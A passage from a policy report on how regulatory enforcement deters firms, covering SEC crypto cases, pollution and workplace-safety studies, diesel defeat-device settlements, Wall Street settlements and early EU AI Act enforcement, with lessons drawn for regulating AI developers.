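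The SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, in June 2023 for operating without registering as an exchange, broker or clearing agency. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case proceed, finding that the SEC had plausibly alleged that some tokens on the exchange were securities. But Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to end the government's hostility to crypto, and the SEC got new leaders when he took office. On February 27, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good, saying that it was reforming its approach to crypto and that the decision did not reflect an assessment of the claims.

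The SEC agreed to return most of Ripple's penalty and lift the court's injunction, but Judge Torres refused because the parties could not set aside a final judgment just by agreeing to do so. Both sides withdrew their appeals in August 2025, and the penalty and injunction stayed in place. A company that waits for a change of policy therefore does much better if the change comes before the judgment.

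Both companies gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a political action committee that supported candidates friendly to crypto in the 2024 elections.

Crypto companies called the SEC's approach "regulation by enforcement". They said the agency punished companies under unclear rules and gave them no practical way to register a business that did not fit requirements written for stock exchanges. The burden fell mainly on American companies that were easy to sue, while customers could still use exchanges abroad. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas until it collapsed in 2022, leaving customers with billions of dollars in losses. Coinbase asked the SEC for new rules in July 2022, and the agency refused in December 2023. An appeals court found in January 2025 that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, but did not order it to write new rules.

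Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, thought the law was already clear because courts had applied the 1946 test to many unusual investments. He believed crypto companies had chosen not to comply because their business depended on noncompliance. The SEC had warned as early as 2017 that digital tokens could be securities. In its complaint against Ripple, it also said that lawyers had warned the company's founders of this risk in 2012.

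The court rulings give each side some support. Failla found that the transactions fitted comfortably within the established test, which weakens the claim that nobody could have known. But less than three weeks after Torres's ruling on Ripple, Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, rejected her distinction between institutional and exchange sales in a case against another company, Terraform. Their disagreement suggests that the law on exchange sales was probably not clear to every seller. The argument for deliberate noncompliance is therefore stronger for direct sales to institutions than for trading on exchanges.

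The suit against Ripple deterred at least one company that was not a defendant from offering XRP, but not from offering other unregistered tokens. Coinbase suspended trading in XRP within a month and resumed it only after Torres's ruling. It kept offering other tokens, several of which the SEC later called securities in its case against Coinbase.

Ripple openly made institutional sales that a court found unlawful, so it did not avoid the rule. It paid a penalty for those sales, so it only partly escaped the consequences. Coinbase cannot be classified in the same way, because no court made a final decision on whether it broke the law. It escaped the consequences of a breach only if the SEC was right that there was one.

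The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, one day before it sued Coinbase, and it sued Kraken, another American exchange, later in 2023. By the end of May 2025 it had dropped the Binance and Kraken cases as well as the Coinbase one, so single-firm enforcement does not explain why it gave up. A change of government can end several cases as easily as one. Relying on lawsuits instead of new rules may have mattered more, because an American agency can drop a lawsuit with a short court filing but usually has to consult the public and give reasons before it repeals a rule.

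Even so, a rule provides limited protection if the regulator doesn't enforce it. The statute still required authorization for e-cigarettes, but the FDA announced in its 2026 policy that it would not prioritize enforcing that requirement against certain products. Other enforcers can sometimes act instead. Regulatory Oversight expects some state attorneys general to keep trying to remove unauthorized e-cigarettes from shops. In April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, Oregon's attorney general sued the company under state securities law.

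## Measured effects on firms that were not punished

After the SEC sued Ripple, Coinbase suspended trading in Ripple's token but kept offering others. One episode cannot show how strongly firms usually react when a regulator punishes another firm. Measuring that requires an industry with many firms and a reasonable number of penalties. The largest effects researchers have found are in American paper mills and workplaces, where a single fine or press release seems to have changed the behavior of many firms.

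### Fines on paper mills

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two common water pollutants, and had to report those discharges every month. Over the nine years, the mills committed 423 violations, and the regulators, mostly state agencies, imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

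Shimshack and Ward estimated how a fine changed the likelihood that a mill would exceed its limits in a given month, both for the fined mill and for others in the same state. They controlled for inspections, past emissions, mill size, season and the local economy. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate was about two-thirds lower. Most of the effect came from mills seeing the regulator fine any mill in the state, whether themselves or another. This alone reduced violations by 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second. The fined mill responded only slightly more strongly than the others.

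Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills knew the law but not how strictly the regulator would enforce it, so a fine on a neighbor gave them useful information. The money itself is unlikely to have deterred them, because regulators imposed only about one fine for every 18 violations, which made the expected fine for a violation about $2,700. Increasing the size of a fine by 10 percent reduced violations by only about 1 percent. But regulators did have to impose a fine, as Shimshack and Ward could not detect any effect from the 44 formal notices and orders issued without one.

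The figures on violations come from the mills' own reports, so a fined mill could have just hidden its pollution better. Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this. After fines, mills reported about the same rate of compliance whether or not an inspector was present. Employees also had a reason not to falsify reports, because they risked prison for doing so, while the company paid the fines for pollution.

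Timing is a more serious problem, because regulators do not choose at random when to impose a fine. If they impose one after an unusually bad period, violations might have fallen anyway. Shimshack and Ward partly answer this, because bad periods at a mill faded within about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that a state agency became stricter in several ways at once, and that mills noticed the general change as well as the fine. Only eight of the 23 jurisdictions imposed any fines, so a few such agencies could have considerably affected the result.

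The two-thirds reduction was also small in absolute terms. The average jurisdiction had about nine mills and two violations a year, so the reduction would have prevented one or two violations. Most mills found it easy to comply. On average, they discharged 35 percent of what their permits allowed, and more than half never reported a violation. The fines therefore only had to influence the minority of mills that occasionally exceeded a limit. By contrast, all five AI developers in the earlier example skip the safety tests, and each would have to delay a product to comply.

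Company size may matter too. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* that in the 1980s, American paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If large AI developers are similar, visits and questions will influence them less than orders and penalties.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, began issuing press releases about the worst violators it found. It generally issued one when a penalty reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, and sent it to local newspapers and trade publications. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this threshold to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

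A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 probably differs very little from one with a penalty of $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to publicize the first. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each of them, in the same sector. OSHA did not apply the threshold strictly, so he adjusted for the share of penalties on each side that actually led to a press release. His online appendix gives these results for the following three years:

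| Distance from the publicized workplace | Usual violations per inspection | Change after a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 2.3 | −1.68 (−73%) |
| Up to 10 km | 2.3 | −0.84 (−37%) |
| Up to 25 km | 2.2 | −0.81 (−37%) |
| Up to 50 km | 2.2 | −0.66 (−30%) |

For comparison, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical OSHA inspection led to 48 percent fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Bad publicity for a close neighbor therefore seems to have reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself. But the 73 percent estimate for publicity is imprecise, and the true reduction could have been as small as a fifth. The estimates for larger areas are smaller and more precise.

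Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The number depends on how many workplaces are close enough to be affected. In Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, he explained that after a release, about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry take place within 31 miles (50 km). With 0.66 fewer violations at each, one release prevents about 205 violations. If inspecting a workplace directly prevents about one later violation there (48 percent of 2.2), it takes roughly 200 inspections to prevent as many.

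This ratio would not apply to an industry with five firms. A press release about one AI developer can influence only the other four, so even a very strong effect on each could not replace hundreds of inspections.

The comparison also separates the effect of publicity from the effect of punishment. Employers on both sides of the threshold paid similar penalties, but newspapers heard about only some of them. An AI regulator that fined a developer but kept its findings confidential would lose the benefit Johnson measured.

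Johnson found that publicity had practically no effect in areas with few unionized workplaces. Employers elsewhere probably responded because they feared their own workers' reaction, since a scandal nearby strengthens a union's demands for better safety. They also seem to have improved safety generally, instead of just checking for the problem in the news. Violations of the standards that the publicized workplace had broken fell by the same number as violations of all other standards.

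OSHA records violations only where it inspects, which could distort these results. If press releases led the most dangerous employers to remove hazards, those employers would have fewer accidents and so fewer inspections triggered by accidents. The remaining inspections would then cover a different mix of workplaces. To check this, Johnson looked separately at inspections OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties at nearby workplaces fell by about as much as in the full sample, although this estimate was less certain.

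### Bread prices after a price-fixing case

Block, Nold and Sidak (1978), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, estimated how far the price of white bread exceeded its cost in 20 large American cities from 1965 to 1976. When the Justice Department brought a price-fixing case against bakers in one city, this markup fell in other cities in the same region. It fell more in the city with the case, in the following year.

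The criminal penalties were too small to explain such a response. Fines averaged 0.31 percent of the companies' annual sales, and no defendant went to prison. Bakers had more reason to fear class actions, in which customers sue together for three times the damage. A 1966 change in court rules made these suits easier by including affected customers in the group unless they opted out. In the bread cases that Block and colleagues could trace, settlements averaged 2.87 percent of annual sales, about nine times the fines.

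Block and colleagues therefore split their data around 1970, when class actions became a credible threat in the baking industry. A government case had no detectable effect on nearby cities before then, but a clear effect afterwards. All but one of the class actions followed a Justice Department case, so bakers elsewhere could see such a case as a sign that much larger claims might come.

The evidence is thin because it rests on about 200 yearly observations and few cases. Other changes around 1970 could explain the difference between the two periods. For example, federal price controls began in 1971, although Block and colleagues tried to account for them.

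Studies of the prosecuted companies make the result harder to interpret. In *Does Horizontal Price Fixing Raise Price?*, Newmark (1988) found that indicting bakers in Seattle had no effect on the price of bread. In *Antitrust and Prices*, Sproul (1993) examined 25 price-fixing cases and found that, allowing for other influences, prices were on average 7 percent higher four years after the indictment. It would be odd if prosecution regularly lowered prices in neighboring cities but not among the companies prosecuted. One possible explanation is that the Justice Department sometimes prosecuted agreements that had hardly raised prices, so there was little increase to reverse.

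The bread study suggests that a small fine can deter other firms if it makes a large private claim more likely. AI safety rules probably would not get this support from private claims, because a developer that skips a safety test may not have harmed anyone yet, while customers who overpay for bread can calculate their loss.

### Competition and gaps in monitoring

Other studies show why firms may ignore the rules even when they know that the regulator punishes violations. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests by more than 11,000 private testing stations. Drivers generally want their cars to pass, and a station that fails a car risks losing the customer to a more lenient competitor. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

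Universal-Rundle feared a similar situation, in which a firm that follows the law loses business to firms that don't. The main weakness of the evidence is that nobody retested the cars, so the researchers had to infer leniency from pass rates. Stations near many competitors may also have differed in other ways. Still, stations lost customers after failing their cars, which is fairly direct evidence that leniency was profitable. A company that sells safety evaluations to AI developers could face the same temptation if developers can choose a more lenient evaluator.

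*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied American air monitors that ran only one day in six, on a schedule that polluters and local officials could look up. Satellite data showed that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off, especially in places at risk of breaking federal air quality standards. Cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments contributed to the pattern. Satellite images cannot identify which factories or drivers changed their behavior, so the study is evidence of a coordinated local response, not of violations by particular firms.

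Zou's result is a reason to be cautious about official compliance figures in general. If firms behave better when they expect a measurement, a regulator that relies only on scheduled measurements will overestimate its own effect. Shimshack and Ward tested for this by comparing months with and without an inspection, but they could not rule out that mills cut their pollution briefly for a visit. Similarly, an AI developer that knows when an evaluation will happen and which version of a model it will cover could take more care over that version than over the ones it uses internally.

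### What experiments add

None of these studies randomly assigned firms to face enforcement, competition or monitoring. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between firms that they know about. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, so any large difference that appears later almost certainly comes from the treatment. Johnson's threshold comes close to random assignment, but only for penalties near $40,000.

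*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory normally chose and paid its own. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. They later added bonuses for accuracy.

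Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standards, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the fixed fee, the repeat measurements or the random assignment mattered most. The results do make Bennett and colleagues' explanation more convincing, because auditors reported more honestly once they no longer depended on pleasing the factory.

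In the second Gujarat experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection for a random group of factories, but compliance rose only slightly. Officials had to assign the extra visits at random, and these visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones officials chose themselves. According to a model based on the results, inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

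This agrees with the findings on paper mills, where one more inspection had a much smaller effect than one more fine. It also supports letting a regulator choose its targets, even though the targets may complain that it singled them out. But a regulator needs information to choose well. The Gujarat officials already had a good idea which factories were the dirtiest, while a new AI regulator may know much less about which developers take the greatest risks.

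In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory test of Harrington's scheme, participants acting as firms broke the rule more often when complying cost more, but their behavior changed gradually instead of switching at the point where a violation became profitable. They attribute this to ordinary decision mistakes. A large developer with a legal department might make fewer mistakes and so respond more sharply to its incentives, whether those favor compliance or violation.

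None of these experiments measured general deterrence directly. The Gujarat studies compared treated factories with untreated ones, and each laboratory participant dealt only with the inspector. If untreated factories had also become more careful, the treatment would have looked weaker than it was. To measure the effect on bystanders, researchers have to randomly assign whole towns or industries to treatment, so that only some bystanders have a punished neighbor. A handful of AI developers operate worldwide, so there is no separate group to compare them with.

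### When deterrence spreads

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the strong effects come from settings where the regulator acted within months and regulated many similar firms that heard about each other's penalties. Strong effects did not always require close monitoring, since OSHA inspects only some workplaces. The table compares these settings with AI developers, assuming that cases against developers take about as long as EU antitrust cases.

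| Condition | Paper mills | Workplaces | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator can detect a breach | Monthly reports and about one inspection a year | Inspectors visit only some workplaces | Easy for published documents, hard for dangerous capabilities |
| The penalty comes soon | Usually within a year | OSHA has six months to issue a citation | About four years, before any appeal |
| Other firms hear about it | Evidently, within the same state | Yes, through press releases | They would hear of a fine, but perhaps not of earlier steps |
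| Firms are similar | Same pollutants and type of permit | Same sector and area | Similar products, but different countries and safety methods |
| Complying is affordable | Most mills were far below their limits | Varies | Testing may delay a release |

Speed is probably the biggest obstacle. Suppose a fine on one developer worked as well as a fine on a paper mill, reducing breaches across the industry by 64 percent in the first year, 27 percent in the second and not at all after that. One fine every four years would then reduce breaches by only 23 percent on average. Firms may forget more slowly than this, since the effect of OSHA's press releases lasted three years without clearly fading. But even a lasting effect starts only when the first case produces a visible result.

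Until then, competitors may draw the opposite lesson. Shimshack and Ward point out that a firm that sees violations go unpunished may lower its estimate of the risk of punishment. A developer has good reason to lower its estimate if it watches a rival break a rule for four years while the regulator exchanges letters with the rival's lawyers. If a court then annuls the fine, as happened with the rebate finding against Intel, the regulator's reputation could be weaker than it was before the case.

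A new regulator's first penalty could influence developers more than a similar penalty from an agency with a long record. Mills learned from fines because they were unsure how strict their regulator was, and developers will be even less sure about an authority that has never fined anyone. The small number of developers also helps, because each remaining firm has a good chance of being punished next. If the regulator has punished one of five firms and will pursue one of the other four at random, each of them has a one in four chance of being chosen. A penalty of more than four times the gain from the breach would then deter them all, as long as they expect the next case to come soon.

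Developers would certainly hear about a large fine on a competitor, but they might not think it applied to them. Mills in the same state had the same regulator and similar permits. In data protection, by contrast, Meta relied on a different legal ground from Google and answered to the Irish regulator. It did not start asking for consent when France fined Google, and it could reasonably believe that the decision had little bearing on it. AI developers that operate from different countries and use different safety tests may reason the same way, unless the regulator explains which general duty the punished firm broke.

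The pressures that made small penalties powerful may also have no equivalent in AI. Bakers feared damages claims, and employers feared unions. AI developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace and who might demand better safety practices after a scandal at a competitor, but those researchers could instead decide that their own company is already more careful.

A regulator can publicize its cases more easily than it can speed them up. OSHA announces large penalties when it issues them, before employers have finished contesting them, and Johnson measured the effects of those announcements. An AI regulator could also publish its preliminary findings and name the duty it thinks a developer broke, so that competitors could react years before the final appeal. Some of those findings would turn out to be wrong, though, and a later correction might not repair the developer's reputation.

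## Cases brought against a whole industry at once

A regulator that acts against all offenders together doesn't have to rely on general deterrence, because every firm faces its own order. American regulators have tried this with truck engines, stock research and bankers' text messages. In the engine and research cases, most of the leading firms accepted similar duties on the same day. In the text message cases, regulators settled with more than 100 firms over about three years, and some early settlers complained that later ones got better terms.

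### Seven engine makers in 1998

Injecting fuel slightly earlier makes a diesel engine use less fuel but emit more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harm the lungs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused manufacturers of programming their engines to inject fuel earlier on the highway than during the official 20-minute emissions test. The engines passed the test, then emitted up to three times the legal limit on the road. Under American law, such software is a "defeat device".

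The EPA discovered the problem in 1997, when it tested one company's engine. On October 22, 1998, the government settled with seven companies that together had 95 percent of the American market, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). The case covered about 1.3 million engines, and the companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties. The government expected their total costs, mostly for cleaner engines, to exceed $1 billion. The time from discovery to settlement was less than two years, about half the average time the European Commission needed to decide an antitrust case against one company or group.

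Each company signed its own consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. *United States v. Volvo Powertrain Corporation* (2012), a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes a session at which the companies' lawyers negotiated together. The decrees were similar so that no company could gain an advantage by bargaining for better terms. They also shared a main deadline of October 1, 2002, when new truck engines had to start meeting a standard that would otherwise have applied from January 2004.

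Until then, the companies could keep selling engines that exceeded the existing limit. They had to reduce emissions by the end of 1998, but the EPA later put the engines' highway emissions at 6 grams per unit of work, above the limit of 4. The companies claimed that removing the software at once would make the engines unmarketable. The EPA could have refused to certify the engines, which would have shut down the assembly lines, but it could hardly do that to almost every maker of heavy truck engines in the country. The threat would have been more credible against a single company, because competitors could have supplied the trucks.

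### The dispute over the deadline

A company that missed the 2002 deadline could still sell its engines if it paid a penalty on each one. The EPA set these penalties to match the cost of complying, so that late companies would gain no advantage. Companies could also use credits for reducing emissions elsewhere.

In 2001 Cummins and Mack Trucks announced that they would meet the deadline. Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the court to postpone it, arguing that the cost was far higher than anyone had expected. They put it at $14,189 per engine, while the EPA estimated $8,943. Cummins opposed the delay because it had already invested in the new engines and would be at a severe disadvantage if its competitors got more time.

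In *United States v. Caterpillar, Inc* (2002), the court refused the delay. It found that the companies had anticipated possible cost increases when they signed the decrees, and that a delay would deprive those that complied of the level playing field the decrees had promised. In the FTC cases, firms had asked for delay because their competitors were not under orders. Here all the main manufacturers were under similar decrees, and one of them asked the court to hold the others to the deadline.

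Manufacturers still did not compete on equal terms. *Air Pollution* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that four manufacturers that had to make the cleaner engines early lost a combined 23 percent of the market between 1998 and September 2003. They lost it to one competitor that did not have to meet the early deadline and two that did but postponed the new engines and instead paid penalties or offset the extra pollution. Other factors contributed, and the losses had begun before October 2002, but manufacturers and trucking companies told the GAO that the new engines were at a competitive disadvantage.

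Caterpillar was one of the companies that paid, and it expected $37 million in penalties for 2003 (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2003). In one class of engine, it planned to make about 33,800 that did not meet the standard but pay the penalty, about $2,500 each, on only 3,300 of them. Emission credits may account for the rest. A payment option can therefore bring back the problem of going first, even when every firm has the same deadline, if paying is more attractive than complying.

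Truck buyers also got around the deadline by buying old engines before it arrived. Of ten large trucking companies the GAO interviewed, eight put off buying large numbers of trucks with the new engines, and most of these bought more used trucks or older models than they had planned. The decrees prohibited manufacturers from stockpiling engines but did not bind their customers, who had not signed them. ENR's *EPA Is Probing Whether Manufacturers Undercut Clean Engine Sales* reported that the EPA was investigating whether some manufacturers were encouraging customers to buy early. The EPA had expected two of the main measures to prevent about 4 million tons of nitrogen oxides, and the GAO concluded that some of this reduction would come later than planned.

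### Rivals that report each other

The common terms did give manufacturers a reason to watch one another. In late 2004 Volvo Penta asked the EPA to certify eleven families of engines for off-road use. The EPA approved them under the ordinary standard. A competing manufacturer then suggested that the engines should have met the stricter standard in the decree, because another Volvo company, Volvo Powertrain, had built them at a plant in Sweden.

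The government demanded about $72 million from Volvo Powertrain in 2008. The company replied that Volvo Penta had never signed the decree. The District Court rejected this defense in 2012 because the decree covered engines from any plant the signatory had owned or operated since January 1998, regardless of who sought the certificate. An appeals court agreed in *United States v. Volvo Powertrain Corp* (2014).

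A regulator could use similar wording to stop an AI developer from escaping an order by releasing its model through a sister company. The Volvo case also suggests that competitors will help a regulator when they have the same duties, as Universal-Rundle eventually did for the FTC. But the final ruling came almost ten years after Volvo Penta applied for its certificates, so acting against a whole industry at the start doesn't prevent slow individual cases later.

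### Volkswagen, other carmakers and Cummins

The 1998 settlement did not end the use of defeat devices. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen, which had not been part of the settlement, of using software that reduced emissions during tests. Volkswagen said 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. The EPA then expanded its testing of other manufacturers' diesel cars, which led to a case against Fiat Chrysler. In 2020 Daimler, the parent of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay a civil penalty of more than $850 million.

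In December 2023 Cummins, one of the original seven, agreed to pay $1.675 billion. The Justice Department alleged that it had put defeat devices in 630,000 engines for Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 and had failed to disclose emission control devices on 330,000 later engines. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing. The case had taken four and a half years, according to FreightWaves' *Cummins will pay $1.675B fine for engine emissions violations*.

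The table compares the penalties, using figures for Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler from Fortune (2024) and an estimate of 590,000 Volkswagen vehicles in the United States.

| Case | Engines or vehicles in the US | Penalties | Per engine or vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million | $83.4 million | $64 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 | About 590,000 | $4.3 billion | About $7,300 |
| Fiat Chrysler, 2019 | Over 100,000 | $305 million | About $3,000 |
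| Cummins, 2023 | 960,000 | $1.675 billion | About $1,700 |

The 1998 penalty comes to only about $120 per engine in 2023 dollars. The figures leave out the cost of repairs and cleaner engines, which in the 1998 case was much larger than the penalty. Volkswagen had also deceived regulators when they asked about its emissions, and part of its payment was a criminal penalty. Still, the difference is so large that the number of companies involved probably weakened the government's position in 1998.

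The 1998 settlement also led to less thorough repairs than the Cummins case. Many older truck engines would get cleaner software only when their owners had them rebuilt, and the GAO found that owners were putting this off. Cummins, by contrast, had to recall more than 600,000 trucks, according to the Justice Department's *United States and California Announce Diesel Engine Manufacturer Cummins Inc. Agrees to Pay a Record $1.675 Billion Civil Penalty*.

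Cummins's alleged violations are evidence against lasting specific deterrence. They began with 2013 models, about 14 years after the court approved the company's decree, and continued for several model years after the Volkswagen scandal. General deterrence seems to have failed too, since the carmakers had seen the government pursue the truck-engine makers, General Motors in 1995, and Honda and Ford in 1998. Other companies may have been deterred, but a list of violators would not include them.

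The 1998 case improved testing by requiring the seven companies to pass additional tests covering more driving conditions, so that they could not design new software around the old test. *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (Cooke, 2026) credits the scandal with pushing the EPA to adopt much stricter limits for all new trucks, though Cooke works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for such limits. Later cheating by other companies suggests that regulators need to keep testing products in ordinary use after an industry-wide settlement.

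### Ten Wall Street firms in 2003

Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares, and they also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Around 2000, regulators found that some analysts were praising companies to win or keep their business for the bank. Merrill Lynch settled first, in May 2002, paying $100 million and agreeing to separate its analysts from its investment bankers.

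Federal, state and stock-exchange regulators began a joint investigation in April 2002 and reached an agreement in principle with the leading firms that December (SEC, 2002). In April 2003 ten firms, including Merrill, signed the final settlement. They agreed to pay almost $1.4 billion, including $432.5 million to fund independent research (SEC, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions*, 2003).

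The rules of conduct were largely the same for all ten firms. Each had to separate research from investment banking, disclose conflicts of interest and give its customers independent research. The payments ranged from $32.5 million for U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray to $400 million for Salomon Smith Barney, according to Astarita's *Global Billion Dollar Settlement*. The regulators could therefore allow for differences between the firms without giving any of them looser rules.

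Merrill lost little by settling early. Its $100 million payment counted towards its share of the total, and the other firms agreed to similar restrictions within a year. Tait had suggested protecting the first FTC respondent to cooperate by suspending its obligations, but quickly extending those obligations to its competitors gives it much the same protection.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, later compared analysts whose banks did business with a company to analysts whose banks did not. They found that after the reforms, the connected analysts were no longer more likely to issue optimistic recommendations but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations in general also became less informative to investors.

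*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared banks that had settled with banks that had not. Bias fell substantially at the banks that settled but persisted at the others. New conduct rules from the stock exchange and the brokers' self-regulatory body applied to all the banks, so those rules seem to have had little effect without the settlement.

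In this case, action against the leading firms mostly did not change the rest of the industry, and this is some of the most direct evidence on that question. The banks that settled were larger and more prominent, though, so public attention may have restrained them more than the others even without the settlement. If a regulator reached a similar settlement with the three largest of five AI developers, this result would be a reason to keep investigating the other two.

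### Unrecorded messages at financial firms

American securities firms must keep records of their employees' business messages so that regulators can inspect them. Many employees, including senior managers, instead used WhatsApp or personal text messages that their firms did not save. The SEC reached its first large settlement over this in December 2021, with JPMorgan's securities business, and then settled with other firms in groups. Its announcements give these figures for five of the rounds:

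| Announced | Firms | SEC penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion | $69 million |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million | $26 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $393 million | $15 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million | $5 million |

By the end, the campaign had covered more than 100 firms and brought in more than $2 billion in SEC penalties. Other regulators imposed further penalties for the same conduct.

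The average penalty could have fallen even if firms gained nothing by waiting. The biggest banks were in the early rounds, and in September 2022 eight of them paid $125 million each, the same as JPMorgan. Some later firms also received lower penalties because they reported themselves. In September 2024 the SEC settled with one such firm, Qatalyst Partners, without a penalty.

The terms of supervision caused more resentment. Firms that settled early had to hire outside compliance consultants and report to the SEC on their progress. The January 2025 round of settlements had lighter requirements, and afterward a group of firms that had settled earlier asked the SEC to change their terms to match. If firms conclude that later settlements are easier, fewer will want to settle first, and the next campaign may take longer.

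A regulator could prevent this by promising that early settlers will automatically receive any better terms it later gives others for the same conduct. That would discourage the regulator from softening its terms, but it would also make it harder to reward firms that report themselves, unless the promise excluded terms given to those firms.

### Costs of acting against everyone

Industry-wide enforcement uses a lot of a regulator's capacity even when firms settle quickly. Caterpillar's decree, as published by EPA (2013), required quarterly progress reports, a compliance auditor and tests of engines in use. The EPA also had to review the company's plans for pollution-reduction projects. The agency took on similar work for the other manufacturers. This workload may help explain why it approved Volvo Penta's engines until a competitor raised the issue.

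A joint settlement can also leave the law unclear. The engine makers argued that the rules did not clearly prohibit their software, and Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported their claim that the EPA had known about it. A congressional committee later called the EPA "grossly negligent" for failing to fix its flawed test, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *House Report Blasts EPA Over Truck Emissions* (2000). Because all seven companies settled, no court decided whether the software was illegal. The FTC had avoided this problem by bringing a test case against Mohawk.

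Similar terms may also fit some companies badly. The 1998 decrees covered off-road engines, which had not been part of the alleged violation, and the Volvo company that first signed did not sell any. Another Volvo company had to join the case so that the requirement would apply to its engines, and this contributed to the later dispute over Volvo Penta. The research settlement avoided some of this difficulty because all the firms had analysts and investment bankers whom they could separate.

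### When simultaneous action is feasible

Regulators had an advantage in the engine and research cases because there were few major firms, the firms followed essentially the same practice, and the regulators could get evidence from all of them. The EPA could test engines on the road and demand design information, while the securities regulators could read the banks' emails. The cases over unrecorded messages also involved one practice, and firms could search their own employees' phones, but there were too many firms for the SEC to settle with all of them at once.

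This approach would suit a rule requiring AI developers to keep and publish records of their safety tests. A regulator could send five developers the same request and compare their answers within weeks, without proving that any model was dangerous. If several had no records, the regulator could propose the same order and deadline to each.

A duty to test *adequately* would be harder to enforce this way, because a regulator with one team of expert evaluators would have to examine the models one after another. The regulator could reduce the advantage of being examined last by imposing the same interim safeguards on all five until it finished.

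## The first European Union cases under the AI Act

In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies. By December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Every developer has to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The act treats the most advanced models as posing "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Developers of these models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI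 Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents.

Four articles contain the main enforcement powers:

| Article | Power | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it | None |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
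| 101 | Fine a developer | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model or demand changes without formal proceedings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, requires proceedings only if the Commission is considering a fine.

In an evaluation, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It is harder for a developer to prepare a model for tests it can't see, so the results should be less distorted than those of the scheduled air monitoring in Zou's study.

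The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has recently worked for any developer. This check should reduce the pressure that made vehicle testing stations lenient, but it may rule out some of the few people with the right experience.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects. This looks easier to prove than the irreparable harm antitrust law requires, but the test is new and nobody knows how the courts will apply it.

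A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. As Christoph explains, the Commission can make these binding and take no further action. That would be quicker than a contested case, but other developers would learn less from it about what the law requires. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly.

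### How much a fine could deter

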